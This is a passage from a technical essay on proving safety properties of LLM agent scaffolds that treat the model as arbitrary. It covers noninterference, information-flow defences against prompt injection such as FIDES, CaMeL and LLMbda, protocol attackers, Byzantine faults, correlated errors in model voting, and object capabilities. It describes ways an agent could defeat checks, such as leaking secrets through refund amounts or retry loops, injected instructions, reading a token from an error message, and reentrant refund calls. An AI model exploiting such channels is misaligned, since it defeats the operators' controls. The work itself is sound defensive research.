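If a requirement on single traces holds for the verified program, it also holds for the real system, because every real trace is also a trace of the verified program. This is true for liveness as well as safety. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) states the general rule that refinement never invalidates a property of single traces.

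P4 does not hold for the verified program, because the model may never return Done. If the scaffold closed leftover tickets itself, a proof of P4 would carry over just as the proof of P1 does. Some liveness properties, such as termination of the refund loop, survive with no change to the scaffold, provided each model call returns or times out.

Claims about what an agent *can* do fail in the other way. The verified program can pay a customer the 60 they are owed, but not if its model always returns Done. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of claim to compare agent designs by whether any model exists with which a design could solve a given task. If none exists, the scaffold is at fault, but the existence of one doesn't show that the shop's own model would solve the task.

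| Requirement | True of the verified program? | Would a proof carry over to the real agent? |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 paid per ticket (P1) | Yes | Yes |
| No refund before a lookup (P2) | Yes | Yes |
| At most eight model calls per ticket | Yes | Yes |
| Every ticket eventually closed (P4) | No | Yes |
| Every reply is true | No | Yes |
| The agent can solve the task | Yes | No |
| 95% of valid claims succeed | Undefined, as havoc has no probabilities | No |

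Probabilities that come from the scaffold's own random numbers survive. Suppose the scaffold sends each requested refund to a human reviewer with probability 0.1, and draws the random number only after the model has answered. The model can't predict the draw, so every request has a 10% chance of review, whichever model made it.

If the scaffold writes part of a reply, that part can be true whatever the model returns. For example, if the scaffold ends each reply with "Total refunded so far" and the value of `spent`, that line is true even if the model's own text contradicts it.

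### Comparing two runs

P3, the rule that a reply never depends on another customer's record, is not in the table because checking it means comparing two runs. Information-flow requirements in general need such a comparison, as Finkbeiner (2025) explains in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement on the whole set of traces a *hyperproperty*.

The hyperproperty we need here is *noninterference*. If two runs start in the same state, except that another customer's record contains x in one and x′ in the other, noninterference requires the replies in both runs to be the same.

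If each run has its own independent havoc, every scaffold that lets the model write a reply violates the property as defined. The model can return Reply("Hello") in one run and Reply("Goodbye") in the other, so the replies differ even though neither run has accessed the record.

The two runs must therefore share a model and its random draws. Let f be a function that takes the number of the call and the history so far, and returns the model's answer. P3 requires, for every f, x and x′,

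```
replies(f, x) = replies(f, x')
```

Since f is arbitrary, the model can still return anything, but it must give the same reply whenever the call number and the inputs it has seen are the same. Because f depends on the call number, the model can answer a repeated prompt differently within one run, which it could not do if it were a function of the prompt alone. For a model that samples, f represents one outcome of all its random draws. For every outcome, the replies are the same whatever the record contains, so the probability of each possible reply does not depend on the record.

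Sharing answers is justified only if the record can't reach the model by another route. A provider's memory feature could carry text from one ticket to the next, or the provider could have trained the model on old tickets. In either case, the answers could vary with the record even though the histories agree. A lucky guess doesn't violate P3, because the model would make the same guess whatever the record contained.

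An ordinary verifier can check P3 by *self-composition*. The engineer combines two copies of the program, gives the variables of one copy primed names, and proves a safety property of the pair. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this works for any hyperproperty whose violations always show up in finite parts of two traces. For the refund agent, the copies run round by round, and each pair of model calls becomes

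```
havoc action;  havoc action';
assume history = history' implies action = action';
```

The refund loop as written fails the check. The model can return Lookup(18), where order 18 belongs to another customer. The scaffold adds that record to the history, so the two histories differ. The assumption then no longer guarantees matching answers, and the next two replies can differ. This is a real flaw because a model could copy the record into its reply.

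Suppose the scaffold instead rejects lookups of orders that don't belong to the ticket's customer. The invariant is that the two copies agree on the history and on every scaffold variable. If they agree before a round, they receive the same answer and take the same branch. Any record they fetch belongs to the customer and is the same in both runs. So they also agree after the round, and P3 holds for every model.

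### The refinement paradox

A weaker definition of P3 avoids shared answers by requiring only that the *set* of possible replies be the same whatever the record contains. With havoc this is always true, even of a scaffold that puts every customer's record into the prompt, because the model could return any text regardless of its prompt. But if the real model copies those records into its replies, the real agent violates the requirement that the verified program met.

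Researchers call this the *refinement paradox*. Clarkson and Schneider illustrate it with a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, so they reveal nothing about it. But one refinement of this system always outputs h. Morgan gives the same example in program logic in *The Shadow Knows*. If T is the set of values that v and h can take, the assignment v := h refines "choose v from T".

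Morgan's solution is a stricter kind of refinement. It tracks which values the hidden variable could still have, given what an observer has seen, and excludes replacements that reveal more than the original program did. This works when a programmer chooses the replacement. The shop can't impose it on a language model that has already read the record, but it can control what the model reads. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* cites Roscoe's blunter view that it is sophistry to call a process secure if it is allowed to behave insecurely.

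The hyperproperties that always carry over are the *subset-closed* ones. If a set of traces has such a property, so does every subset of it. All properties of single traces qualify. So does the requirement that any two traces with the same public inputs look the same to the public, because removing traces can't create a new pair. The requirement on possible replies does not qualify, because it requires certain traces to exist. A limit on the mean response time across traces doesn't qualify either. If requests take 1 second in one trace and 9 seconds in another, the mean is 5 seconds, but removing the faster trace raises it to 9.

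The same distinction matters when a compiler translates a verified scaffold into the code that runs. According to *Trace-Relating Compiler Correctness and Secure Compilation* (2019), a compiler that adds no traces preserves every subset-closed hyperproperty.

The proof of the shared-answer version of P3 covers each function f separately. For any outcome of its random draws, the shop's model is one of these functions, so the property transfers to it without trace inclusion. Putting the traces from all the functions into one set would violate the pairwise requirement, because traces from different functions can differ for reasons unrelated to the record.

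### Labels on data

The refund agent can easily keep other customers' records away from the model, but many agents have to read sensitive or untrusted data and then act. *Information-flow control* lets an agent read such data but restricts the actions it can take afterwards. Each value carries a label such as "secret" or "untrusted", and anything computed from it inherits the label. The scaffold checks the labels before each consequential action. The model's answer inherits the labels of everything in its context, so the check doesn't depend on how the model used that context.

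The checks must cover everything an outsider can observe. Suppose the refund scaffold let the model look up any order but blocked replies afterwards. The model could still encode what it had read in the size of a refund, and a choice among 100 amounts conveys about 6.6 bits. P3 covers only replies, so it would have to be extended to payments.

Labels also protect against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The two runs then differ in the untrusted text instead of a secret, and the agent must make the same payments in both.

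A plain version of this scheme soon makes an agent useless, because one untrusted email in the conversation taints every later answer. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to avoid this by storing untrusted data in variables that the model can refer to but not read. If the agent needs information from them, FIDES queries a separate model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with attacks planted in the data. With policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1.

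The confidentiality guarantee of FIDES is weaker than noninterference. It covers secrets that the agent copies or computes with, but not secrets that the agent reveals through which branch it takes. For example, a program that sends one fixed message if a record is marked "VIP" and another if it isn't can reveal the mark without copying it.

CaMeL, another defence, has one model write a program from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the program and checks labels at each tool call. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found two gaps in its tracking:

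- When a secret decides whether the program changes a variable, leaving the variable alone also reveals something. CaMeL raised the variable's label only if the change took place.
- The tracking stops at the edge of the interpreter. An ordinary retry loop outside it can react to whether the policy blocked an attempt, which reveals one bit, and repeated attempts can reveal a whole secret.

CaMeL has no soundness theorem, and trying to prove one would probably have exposed both gaps. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that strong guarantees are also harder to establish because CaMeL's programs are written in a subset of Python and inherit its dynamic typing, exceptions and reflection.

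Other projects check model-written programs before they run. *Language-Based Agent Control* requires each program to pass a type checker together with the scaffold's code. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) compiles agent code in a restricted mode of the Scala 3 language, which excludes features that could hide what a program can access.

### LLMbda

Garby and colleagues proved noninterference for a whole programming language, LLMbda, so every agent written in it has the guarantee. LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions, with operations that send a prompt, receive an answer, and fork or clear a conversation. An LLMbda program can also parse an answer as code and run it. The code inherits the label of the conversation it came from, so anything computed from an untrusted conversation counts as untrusted, whatever code the model writes.

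Their main theorem establishes *termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference*. It applies to any two inputs that differ only in data the observer may not see. For each input, every visible result has a probability, and these probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some runs never finish. The two lists of probabilities must be *compatible*, though not necessarily equal, which means that some third list is at least as large as both in every entry and adds up to at most 1.

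For example, suppose one input leads to reply A with probability 0.5 and reply B with probability 0.3, while the other gives 0.4 and 0.5. The list (0.5, 0.5) covers both and adds up to 1, so they are compatible. If the other input gave 0.3 and 0.7, a covering list would need at least 0.5 and 0.7, which add up to 1.2. When every run finishes, compatible lists must be equal. When some runs may not finish, the statistical distance between compatible lists is at most the average of the two inputs' probabilities of not finishing.

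When a policy check blocks a run, the run also counts as unfinished, so the block can still reveal information. CaMeL's outer loop could leak information this way repeatedly. In LLMbda, the retry loop is part of the program, so the theorem covers it.

To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define a second way of running programs, which skips any computation as soon as its label exceeds what the observer may see. Skipping gives the same visible probabilities for both inputs because it never uses the hidden data. It also makes each visible result at least as likely as before, because a skipped computation can't get stuck. The skipping version therefore supplies the third list.

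The interpreter is a Lean function that takes an oracle as one of its arguments. Like f above, the oracle maps a call number and a conversation to an answer. In the proofs, the oracle is an arbitrary function. In live use, Lean instead runs code that sends the conversation to a model over the network. The program that calls the model is therefore the one the theorems describe, and Garby and colleagues believe it is the first agent harness with this property. The PocketFlow proof is weaker in this respect because it holds for an operational model rather than for the running Python. However, the Lean theorems assume that all data sources are inside the program, so the behaviour of real external tools needs separate justification.

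Garby and colleagues tested an LLMbda agent called Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Randori resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs (16 tasks, nine attacks, three repetitions and three models). Both failures involved the same task, in which the user tells the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. The agent had used *endorse*, an explicit operation that marks untrusted data as trusted. Without endorsement, Randori blocks this attack, but with Qwen3.7-plus it completed 30 of 48 unattacked runs, compared with 36 with endorsement. A separate theorem shows that endorsing data never leaks secrets, whatever untrusted inputs the attacker chooses.

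The figure of 1,296 runs overstates how thoroughly the labels were tested. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool call or file read that would never appear in a program written before the agent sees the attacker's text. Writing the program first stops most such attacks without any labels. The other 47 combinations account for 423 runs, including both failures.

The comparison with CaMeL is also uncertain. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of 48 unattacked runs, while CaMeL completed 32 without its policy checks and 18 with them. But these runs covered only 16 tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 19 to 27 percentage points on either side. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, which may explain part of its advantage.

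### Agents that must reveal something

Noninterference rules out some agents that do what their users want. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests using the user's calendar, so its replies depend on private data by design.

Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent is *relatively secure* if an attacker who can tell two secrets apart using it could also do so using the reference agent. By this definition, an injected "send your calendar" is harmless, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same information. An injection that makes the agent send a password reset code is a violation, because the reference agent never sends one.

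The main result is a *fence theorem*, which Dongol checked in the proof assistant Isabelle. Suppose that when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. Every plan is then relatively secure against an attacker who sees the contents and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. The theorem covers any model for which each injection causes a single call and a schedule fixed in advance determines when the model obeys. This is narrower than havoc because it excludes models whose obedience depends on a secret.

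The order of events also matters for budgets. If an agent may send only one message and sends the calendar before reading untrusted text, an injection in that text cannot make it send another. If the agent reads the text first, an injection can make it send the reset code instead. The agent stays within the one-message limit in both cases, but the limit protects the reset code only in the first.

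Relative security can also be too lenient. Suppose the reference agent tells an attacker whether a guessed four-digit code is correct. The attacker can distinguish any two codes by guessing one of them, so an injection that reveals the whole code at once still counts as relatively secure. Dongol's stricter *uniform* version rules this out by requiring that the reference agent's input not depend on the secret, and the fence theorem also holds for that version. Neither version guarantees a useful agent, since a monitor that denies every call is relatively secure.

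### Are the surviving properties too weak to matter?

One objection to the method is that it proves only the easy properties. Output from a model that can return anything may still mislead people, manipulate them or give them bad advice, and these may be the harms they fear most.

Moon and Varshney reply that the most consequential failures of agents must cross a boundary that software can control. Their examples include sending data out over the network, copying a model's weights, making irreversible payments, destroying files, changing databases and tampering with monitoring. A scaffold can forbid or limit all of these without judging what the model meant, if it controls every route to them.

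This is a good answer for the refund agent, where the largest losses would come from payments, but it depends on having the right policy. P1 limits each ticket to 100, so an agent with a faulty model could still pay out a million across 10,000 tickets. The shop would also need a daily limit, which would survive for the same reason as P1.

Other harms arise from permitted actions. The refund agent could tell a customer that the deadline for returns has passed when it hasn't, or reject valid claims. A coding agent could write a subtly faulty program to a folder it is allowed to use, and the program would do damage when somebody runs it. The scaffold can guarantee where the file goes but not that the program is harmless.

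A rule against discrimination, such as requiring that refunds not depend on a customer's name, is a form of noninterference. It fails for an arbitrary model that sees the name, but the scaffold can guarantee it by withholding the name and everything that would reveal it.

The method's value therefore depends on what the agent does. It can rule out most of the serious harm from an agent that moves money through a narrow set of actions, but much less of the harm from a chatbot that gives medical advice, because that harm comes from the text itself.

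## What do protocol attackers and Byzantine faults teach about arbitrary adversaries?

Havoc lets the model return any value of the right type, including information that no real model would have, such as a password it was never given. P1 and P2 still hold, because the scaffold's checks work for every value. But some systems are safe only because the adversary lacks a piece of information. Researchers who verify security protocols have dealt with such systems since the early 1980s.

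A security protocol is a short exchange of messages that uses cryptography to keep a secret or to prove who is speaking. *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (Dolev and Yao, 1983) describes an attacker who can read, block, alter and replay every message on the network. The attacker is also a legitimate user, so others may start conversations with them. The only restriction is that the cryptography is perfect, so nobody can decrypt a message without the right key.

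In one of their examples, Alice sends Bob her name and a secret encrypted with Bob's public key. Bob replies with the secret, encrypted with the named sender's public key. An attacker, Zoe, intercepts Alice's message, replaces the name with her own and forwards it, so Bob encrypts the secret for Zoe. Moving the sender's name inside the encrypted part prevents this attack. Intuition is a poor guide here, because if Alice and Bob then encrypt the secret a second time for extra protection, the protocol becomes insecure again.

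### What the attacker can derive

Later researchers wrote the attacker's abilities as deduction rules. In the version that Cortier and Kremer (2017), in *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols*, present, messages are symbolic expressions rather than strings of bits, and the attacker can combine them as follows:

| Operation | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
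|---|---|---|
| Pairing | x and y | the pair (x, y) |
| Unpairing | the pair (x, y) | x and y |
| Encryption with a shared key | x and the key k | x encrypted with k |
| Decryption with a shared key | x encrypted with k, and k | x |
| Encryption with a public key | x and the public key | x encrypted with that key |
| Decryption with a private key | x encrypted with a public key, and the matching private key | x |

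The attacker can send only messages they can build from what they already know using these steps, which don't include guessing a key.

The rules generate infinitely many messages, but an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the attacker can derive a given one. A shortest derivation uses only parts of the known messages and parts of the target. The algorithm therefore adds to the known messages every such part it can derive in one step, and repeats until it finds nothing new.

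In *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, Lowe gave such an attacker to a model checker and found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 17 years. Someone had published an incorrect proof that the protocol was secure. Lowe calls the attacker "the most non-deterministic" intruder, which amounts to a demonic choice among all the messages the intruder can derive.

The protocol is meant to assure Alice and Bob of each other's identity. It uses *nonces*, fresh random numbers that each party generates for a single run. Without the steps for fetching public keys, it has three messages:

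1. Alice sends Bob her nonce Na and her name, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob sends back Na and his own nonce Nb, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends back Nb, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob can read the first message, so Alice takes the return of Na as proof that she is talking to Bob. Bob draws the same conclusion about Alice from the return of Nb.

The attack starts when Alice opens a session with the intruder, who is a legitimate user. The intruder decrypts Alice's first message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it under Alice's name. Bob replies with Alice's nonce Na and his own nonce Nb, encrypted for Alice. The intruder can't read this reply but forwards it to Alice, who finds the nonce she expects and returns Nb, encrypted for the intruder. The intruder now knows Nb and sends it to Bob, who believes he is talking to Alice.

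Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to the second message. Alice then notices that the reply comes from Bob, not the intruder, and stops. The model checker found no attack on the repaired protocol with one initiator and one responder, each running the protocol once. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one.

It is debatable whether the original protocol was wrong. As Cortier and Kremer explain, its designers considered only users who choose to communicate securely, and the attack needs a dishonest user. The designers' assumption about the environment was reasonable in 1978, but it stopped being true as networks grew.

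### A manager's token

Suppose the shop now allows refunds above 100 if a manager approves them. The manager's system signs the ticket number and the amount with a private key, and the signature serves as a token. The model gets a fifth action, LargeRefund(amount, token). The scaffold pays if the token is a valid signature for this ticket and amount and nobody has used it before. P1 now applies only to ordinary refunds, and the shop adds a requirement:

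- **P5.** A manager has approved every large refund.

P5 fails under plain havoc. A token is a string of bits, and havoc can return any string, including the valid signature. The verifier therefore reports a run in which the model produces the manager's signature without having received it.

To rule out this run, the proof can track what the model knows, as Dolev and Yao's approach does for an attacker. Let K be a ghost variable that holds everything the model may have seen, including its training data, all public values, every prompt and tool result, and anything a customer could tell it. The model call becomes

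```
havoc action;
assume every part of action is derivable from K;
```

Signatures need two more deduction rules. Anyone with a message m and the private key can derive the signature on m, and anyone with the signature can derive m. The invariant for P5 is that the private key is not derivable from K, and that a manager has issued every signature that is derivable from K and made with that key.

The second half follows from the first. A derivation can obtain a signature only by creating it, which takes the private key, or by extracting it from a message the model has already received. Since only the manager's system signs with this key, a manager must have issued any signature the model has received. So when the scaffold accepts a token for a ticket and an amount, a manager has approved exactly that refund, and P5 holds.

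The restricted model can still replay any token it has seen. If the token covered only the amount, the model could use it on another ticket, and if the scaffold kept no record of used tokens, the model could use it twice. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, build a complete system around such tokens. They assume that the planning model may propose any action but cannot forge a signature, and they make each token valid for one exact action and one use. Their prototype let through none of 2,560 simulated attacks, while the best configuration with some checks missing let through 65.6%. Zheng and Yang built these attacks from their own list of 32 faults, so the result shows that the checks work as designed but not how often real attackers would succeed.

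### What justifies the restriction?

The assumption about K holds in the running system only if the model cannot guess a token and the scaffold never reveals the key or a token that no manager has issued.

The model's chance of guessing a valid token depends on the token's length. If the token were a random 128-bit number and the model made eight attempts on each of a billion tickets, its chance of succeeding at least once would be about 2 in 10^29. If the token were a six-digit code, fresh for each ticket, eight attempts would succeed with probability 8 in a million, and the chance of at least one success over 100,000 tickets would be about 55%. So P1 holds with certainty, but P5 holds only with very high probability, and only if the token is long enough.

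The engineer has to prove that the scaffold keeps the key secret. Suppose the shop uses a shared secret key instead of a key pair, so the scaffold checks a token by computing the correct one and comparing them. A programmer then adds an error message that includes the expected token. The model can submit a wrong token, read the correct one in the message and submit that. Plain havoc can't distinguish this scaffold from a sound one, because P5 fails for both. With K in the proof, the sound scaffold passes and the faulty one fails at the line that writes the message, because that line adds a token to K that no manager issued. With a key pair, the scaffold holds only the public key, so it has no secret to leak.

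The deduction rules also treat signatures as perfect, while a real attacker can do any computation on the bits. Cryptographers therefore use a *computational* model, in which the attacker is any randomised polynomial-time algorithm. They prove that an algorithm that breaks the protocol could also break the underlying encryption or signature scheme. According to Cortier and Kremer, Martín Abadi and Phillip Rogaway showed that a symbolic proof sometimes implies a computational one. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) went further with a cryptographic library that supports symbolic reasoning and has an implementation provably secure against active attackers. They used it to prove that the protocol Lowe had repaired is secure.

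All of this assumes that the underlying schemes are hard to break, which is a less safe assumption when the adversary is itself a strong model. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack, found with Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens the signature scheme HAWK. No production system was affected. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that both companies, while testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies didn't name the algorithms. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which rest on different mathematics.

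Neither announcement describes a model forging a signature during a task, and the refund agent's model has only eight steps per ticket. But a customer with access to a strong model could spend weeks forging a token and then paste it into a complaint. If the signature scheme is broken, the deduction rules omit something the adversary can do, and P5 can fail even though its proof is correct. The shop should therefore use a post-quantum scheme and make it easy to replace.

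Better still, the manager's system can bypass the model and send the approval straight to the scaffold, which stores the approved ticket and amount in a variable and checks it before paying. P5 then holds under plain havoc, provided the channel from the manager's system is secure. Tokens are useful mainly when an approval has to pass through components that the scaffold doesn't trust.

### How far can a tool check this automatically?

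If a protocol may run any number of times, no algorithm can decide in general whether an attacker can learn a given secret. Cortier and Kremer give a proof that uses a puzzle known to be undecidable. The puzzle is to decide, given a list of word pairs, whether some sequence of them, with repeats allowed, has first words that join into the same text as its second words. In the proof, they build a protocol whose participants extend two encrypted texts with any pair from the list and reveal a secret when the texts match. The attacker can learn the secret exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

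With a fixed number of runs, or sessions, finding an attack becomes decidable and is NP-complete, although the attacker can still construct infinitely many messages. Cortier and Kremer report that tools can typically analyse only two or three sessions in a reasonable time. Other tools, such as ProVerif, allow unlimited sessions by over-approximating the attacker, but they sometimes report attacks that don't exist and may never finish.

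The step limit bounds the model calls on one ticket, but all tickets share the manager's key, so the number of sessions is unlimited. The proof of P5 still covers all the sessions because a person supplied the invariant.

### Byzantine generals

Dolev and Yao's attacker sits between honest parties. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), studied the case where some of the parties themselves are faulty. Several generals surround a city and communicate only by messenger. A commander gives an order, and all loyal generals must carry out the same order, which must be the commander's own if the commander is loyal. Traitors can send any message they like, including different messages to different generals. Engineers now call this kind of unrestricted failure a *Byzantine fault*, and a model call under havoc is a component with such a fault.

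Lamport and colleagues proved that the loyal generals can always succeed against f traitors only if there are at least 3f + 1 generals. To see why three generals aren't enough when one is a traitor, suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander said "retreat". The first lieutenant can't tell whether the other lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders. Lieutenants must obey a loyal commander, so the first lieutenant has to attack in either case. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who hears "retreat" from the commander has to retreat. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

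This argument fails if the generals can sign their messages with unforgeable signatures, because a lieutenant can then show the other the commander's signed order. Lamport and colleagues proved that such signatures let the loyal generals succeed against any number of traitors. As with the manager's token, limiting what the adversary can forge allows a much stronger guarantee.

### Can several models outvote a faulty one?

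One way to try to protect an agent is to ask several models and take the majority answer. If at most f models fail and all the others return the same correct answer, 2f + 1 models are enough, because the scaffold is trusted and counts the votes itself. Lamport's bound of 3f + 1 applies when agents have to reach agreement among themselves by exchanging messages, with no trusted counter.

Both numbers presume that at most f models fail. Under havoc all of them may fail, so no number of votes helps. To rely on voting, the shop would need a reason to believe that the number of failures is limited. Designers of redundant hardware usually justify such a limit by arguing that machines break independently. If three models independently err on 5% of tickets each, at least two err on only about 0.7% of tickets. If they are copies of one model that err on the same tickets, the majority is wrong on 5%,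 the same as a single model.

Recent measurements show that even different models tend to fail together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

```
n / (1 + (n - 1) φ)
```

With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, this comes to about 2.2. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and roughly 94% for nine independent voters of the same quality. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. Some of these errors may be defensible, because Kohli chose many items on which people also disagree and counted the majority view of 100 annotators as correct.

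Mathematics problems leave less room for such disagreement. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. An error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail, and with only 17 cases the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. When every model fails, no method that picks one of the models' answers, including voting, can produce the right one. Chen also proves that the correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often they all fail together, so a low average correlation wouldn't justify a limit on f.

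Models that fail tend to give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for majority voting. On the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

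Buying models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If each model accepts a proportion p of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

```
p² + ρ p (1 - p)
```

With p = 10%, this is 1% for independent models and 3.7% when ρ is 0.3. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the shared error rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. More accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language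 Models* (2025) reports that their errors are more strongly correlated.

These studies used ordinary questions, but an attacker can choose inputs more likely to mislead the models. If some complaints mislead most models at once, the attacker needs to find only one. All the models read the same complaint, so an instruction hidden in it can affect them all.

The shop may still want a vote, because voting can reduce everyday mistakes when the voters are of similar quality and fail on different tickets. The proof of P1 still holds with a vote, as it does with a search over sampled answers. But the evidence doesn't support a proof that assumes at most f models fail.

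### Agreement when messages are late

Byzantine agreement also has a problem with time. Suppose the shop runs its scaffold on several servers so that refunds continue when one crashes. The servers must agree on the order of payments, or two could each approve 60 on the same ticket.

Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee that the servers ever reach a decision if messages may take arbitrarily long, even if no server sends false messages and at most one crashes. The other servers can't distinguish a crashed server from a slow one. If they wait for it, they may wait forever, and if they go on without it, they may contradict a decision it has already made. The proof starts from a state in which both outcomes are still possible and shows that an adversary who controls only the delays can keep both possible forever, even though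 every message eventually arrives.

The theorem rules out guaranteed progress, but a protocol can still guarantee safety, meaning that no two servers ever decide differently. In 1988, Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer showed how to recover progress under a weak assumption called *partial synchrony*. In one version, messages arrive within a known time limit, but only after some unknown moment. Their protocols never produce conflicting decisions, however late the messages are, and they reach a decision once messages start arriving on time. With Byzantine faults, this takes 3f + 1 servers, even if they sign their messages.

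The shop can divide its proofs the same way, proving P1 without assuming anything about the model or the network, and P4 under an explicit assumption about when they respond usefully. If that assumption fails for an afternoon, some tickets stay open but the shop doesn't overpay. The theorem doesn't apply to a scaffold on a single server, which can use its own clock to stop waiting and doesn't need to reach agreement with other servers.

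### Running untrusted programs next to trusted code

So far, the adversary has only sent messages or returned values. Many agents also run programs that the model writes, and P1 no longer holds if such a program runs as Python inside the scaffold's process. Research on *object capabilities* shows how P1 could hold in a different language.

In an object-capability language, code can use an object only if it holds a reference to it. It can get a reference by creating the object or by receiving the reference from code that already has it, but it can't forge one. This is much like the rules for Dolev and Yao's attacker, with references in place of keys. The shop could offer refunds to the model's program like this:

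```
make_refund():
    spent := 0
    return function refund(a):
        if a > 0 and spent + a <= 100:
            spent := spent + a
            pay(a)
```

The scaffold calls make_refund once per ticket and gives the program only the function refund. The program can call refund any number of times, with any amounts, and pass it to other code. Because the program has no reference to spent or pay, it can't change the counter or pay out money directly.

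A trusted program is *robustly safe* if none of its assertions can fail, whatever untrusted code runs alongside it. David Swasey, Deepak Garg and Derek Dreyer took this notion from work on security protocols and developed a program logic for it in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns* (2017). The engineer verifies only the trusted code and shows that everything it exposes is safe for anyone to use. A theorem, checked in the proof assistant Coq, then extends the guarantee to every untrusted program.

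Swasey and colleagues also verified several standard patterns for sharing objects safely. One of them, the caretaker, lets the owner of an object withdraw access later. The scaffold could use a caretaker to disable refund when a ticket closes, even if the model's program has kept a copy of the function.

Arbitrary code is a stronger adversary than an arbitrary value, because code can call back. Suppose a programmer lets the model's program supply a function, notify, that runs before each payment:

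```
function refund(a, notify):
    if a > 0 and spent + a <= 100:
        notify(a)
        spent := spent + a
        pay(a)
```

The program calls refund with an amount of 60 and a notify function that requests another refund of 60. During the inner call, spent is still 0, so the call passes the check and pays. The outer call has already passed its check, so it pays too, for a total of 120. A proof that applied havoc only to the amount would miss this run. A proof of robust safety has to allow for anything notify might do, so it can't rely on the earlier check once notify returns. Updating spent before calling notify fixes the problem.

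The language Swasey and colleagues study also lets threads run in parallel, so refund would need a lock there too, for the same reason as with the two workers on one ticket.

Whether such a proof applies to a real agent depends on the language that runs the model's program. Python doesn't protect the variables a function keeps. Any code that has a reference to `refund` can reach `spent` through the function's `__closure__` attribute and set it back to 0.

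## How do guarantees about the parts combine into a guarantee about the whole?

The proofs so far trust the scaffold and assume nothing about the model's judgement. Some requirements need a position in between. Suppose the shop adds a second model call to the refund agent. The first model, the proposer, requests a refund as before. A second model, the reviewer, then receives the order's record and the proposed amount, and returns Approve or Reject. The code that pays becomes

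```
havoc a;          (the proposer's amount)
havoc verdict;    (the reviewer's answer)
if looked_up and a > 0 and spent + a <= 100 and verdict = Approve:
    pay a;  spent := spent + a
```

The shop wants the reviewer because of a new requirement:

- **P6.** The shop's refund policy allows every refund that the agent pays.

The policy is a page of prose about late and damaged goods, so the scaffold can't test it. If both calls can return anything, P6 fails because the reviewer may approve anything, so a proof of P6 needs an assumption about the reviewer. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* is a way to state such assumptions and combine the proofs that rely on them.

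### Contracts

A *contract* is a pair (A, G) of sets of runs. The assumption A describes how the environment behaves, and the guarantee G describes what the component does. A component satisfies the contract if each of its runs is in G or outside A. In one contract for the scaffold, A is "the reviewer approves only refunds that the policy allows" and G is P6.

One contract *refines* another if it allows every environment that the other allows and guarantees at least as much (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026, *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*). Formally, a contract with assumption A1 and guarantee G1 refines one with assumption A2 and guarantee G2 if A1 ⊇ A2 and G1 ⊆ G2. Before comparing the guarantees, one adds to each all the runs that break its contract's assumption, because the contract doesn't restrict the component in those runs. Any component that satisfies the first contract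 then also satisfies the second.

Havoc corresponds to the weakest assumption in this scheme, that the call returns a value of the declared type and changes nothing else. The proof of P1 uses only this assumption, so the resulting contract refines every contract that guarantees P1 under a further assumption about the model, such as that it never returns a negative amount.

### The plain rule

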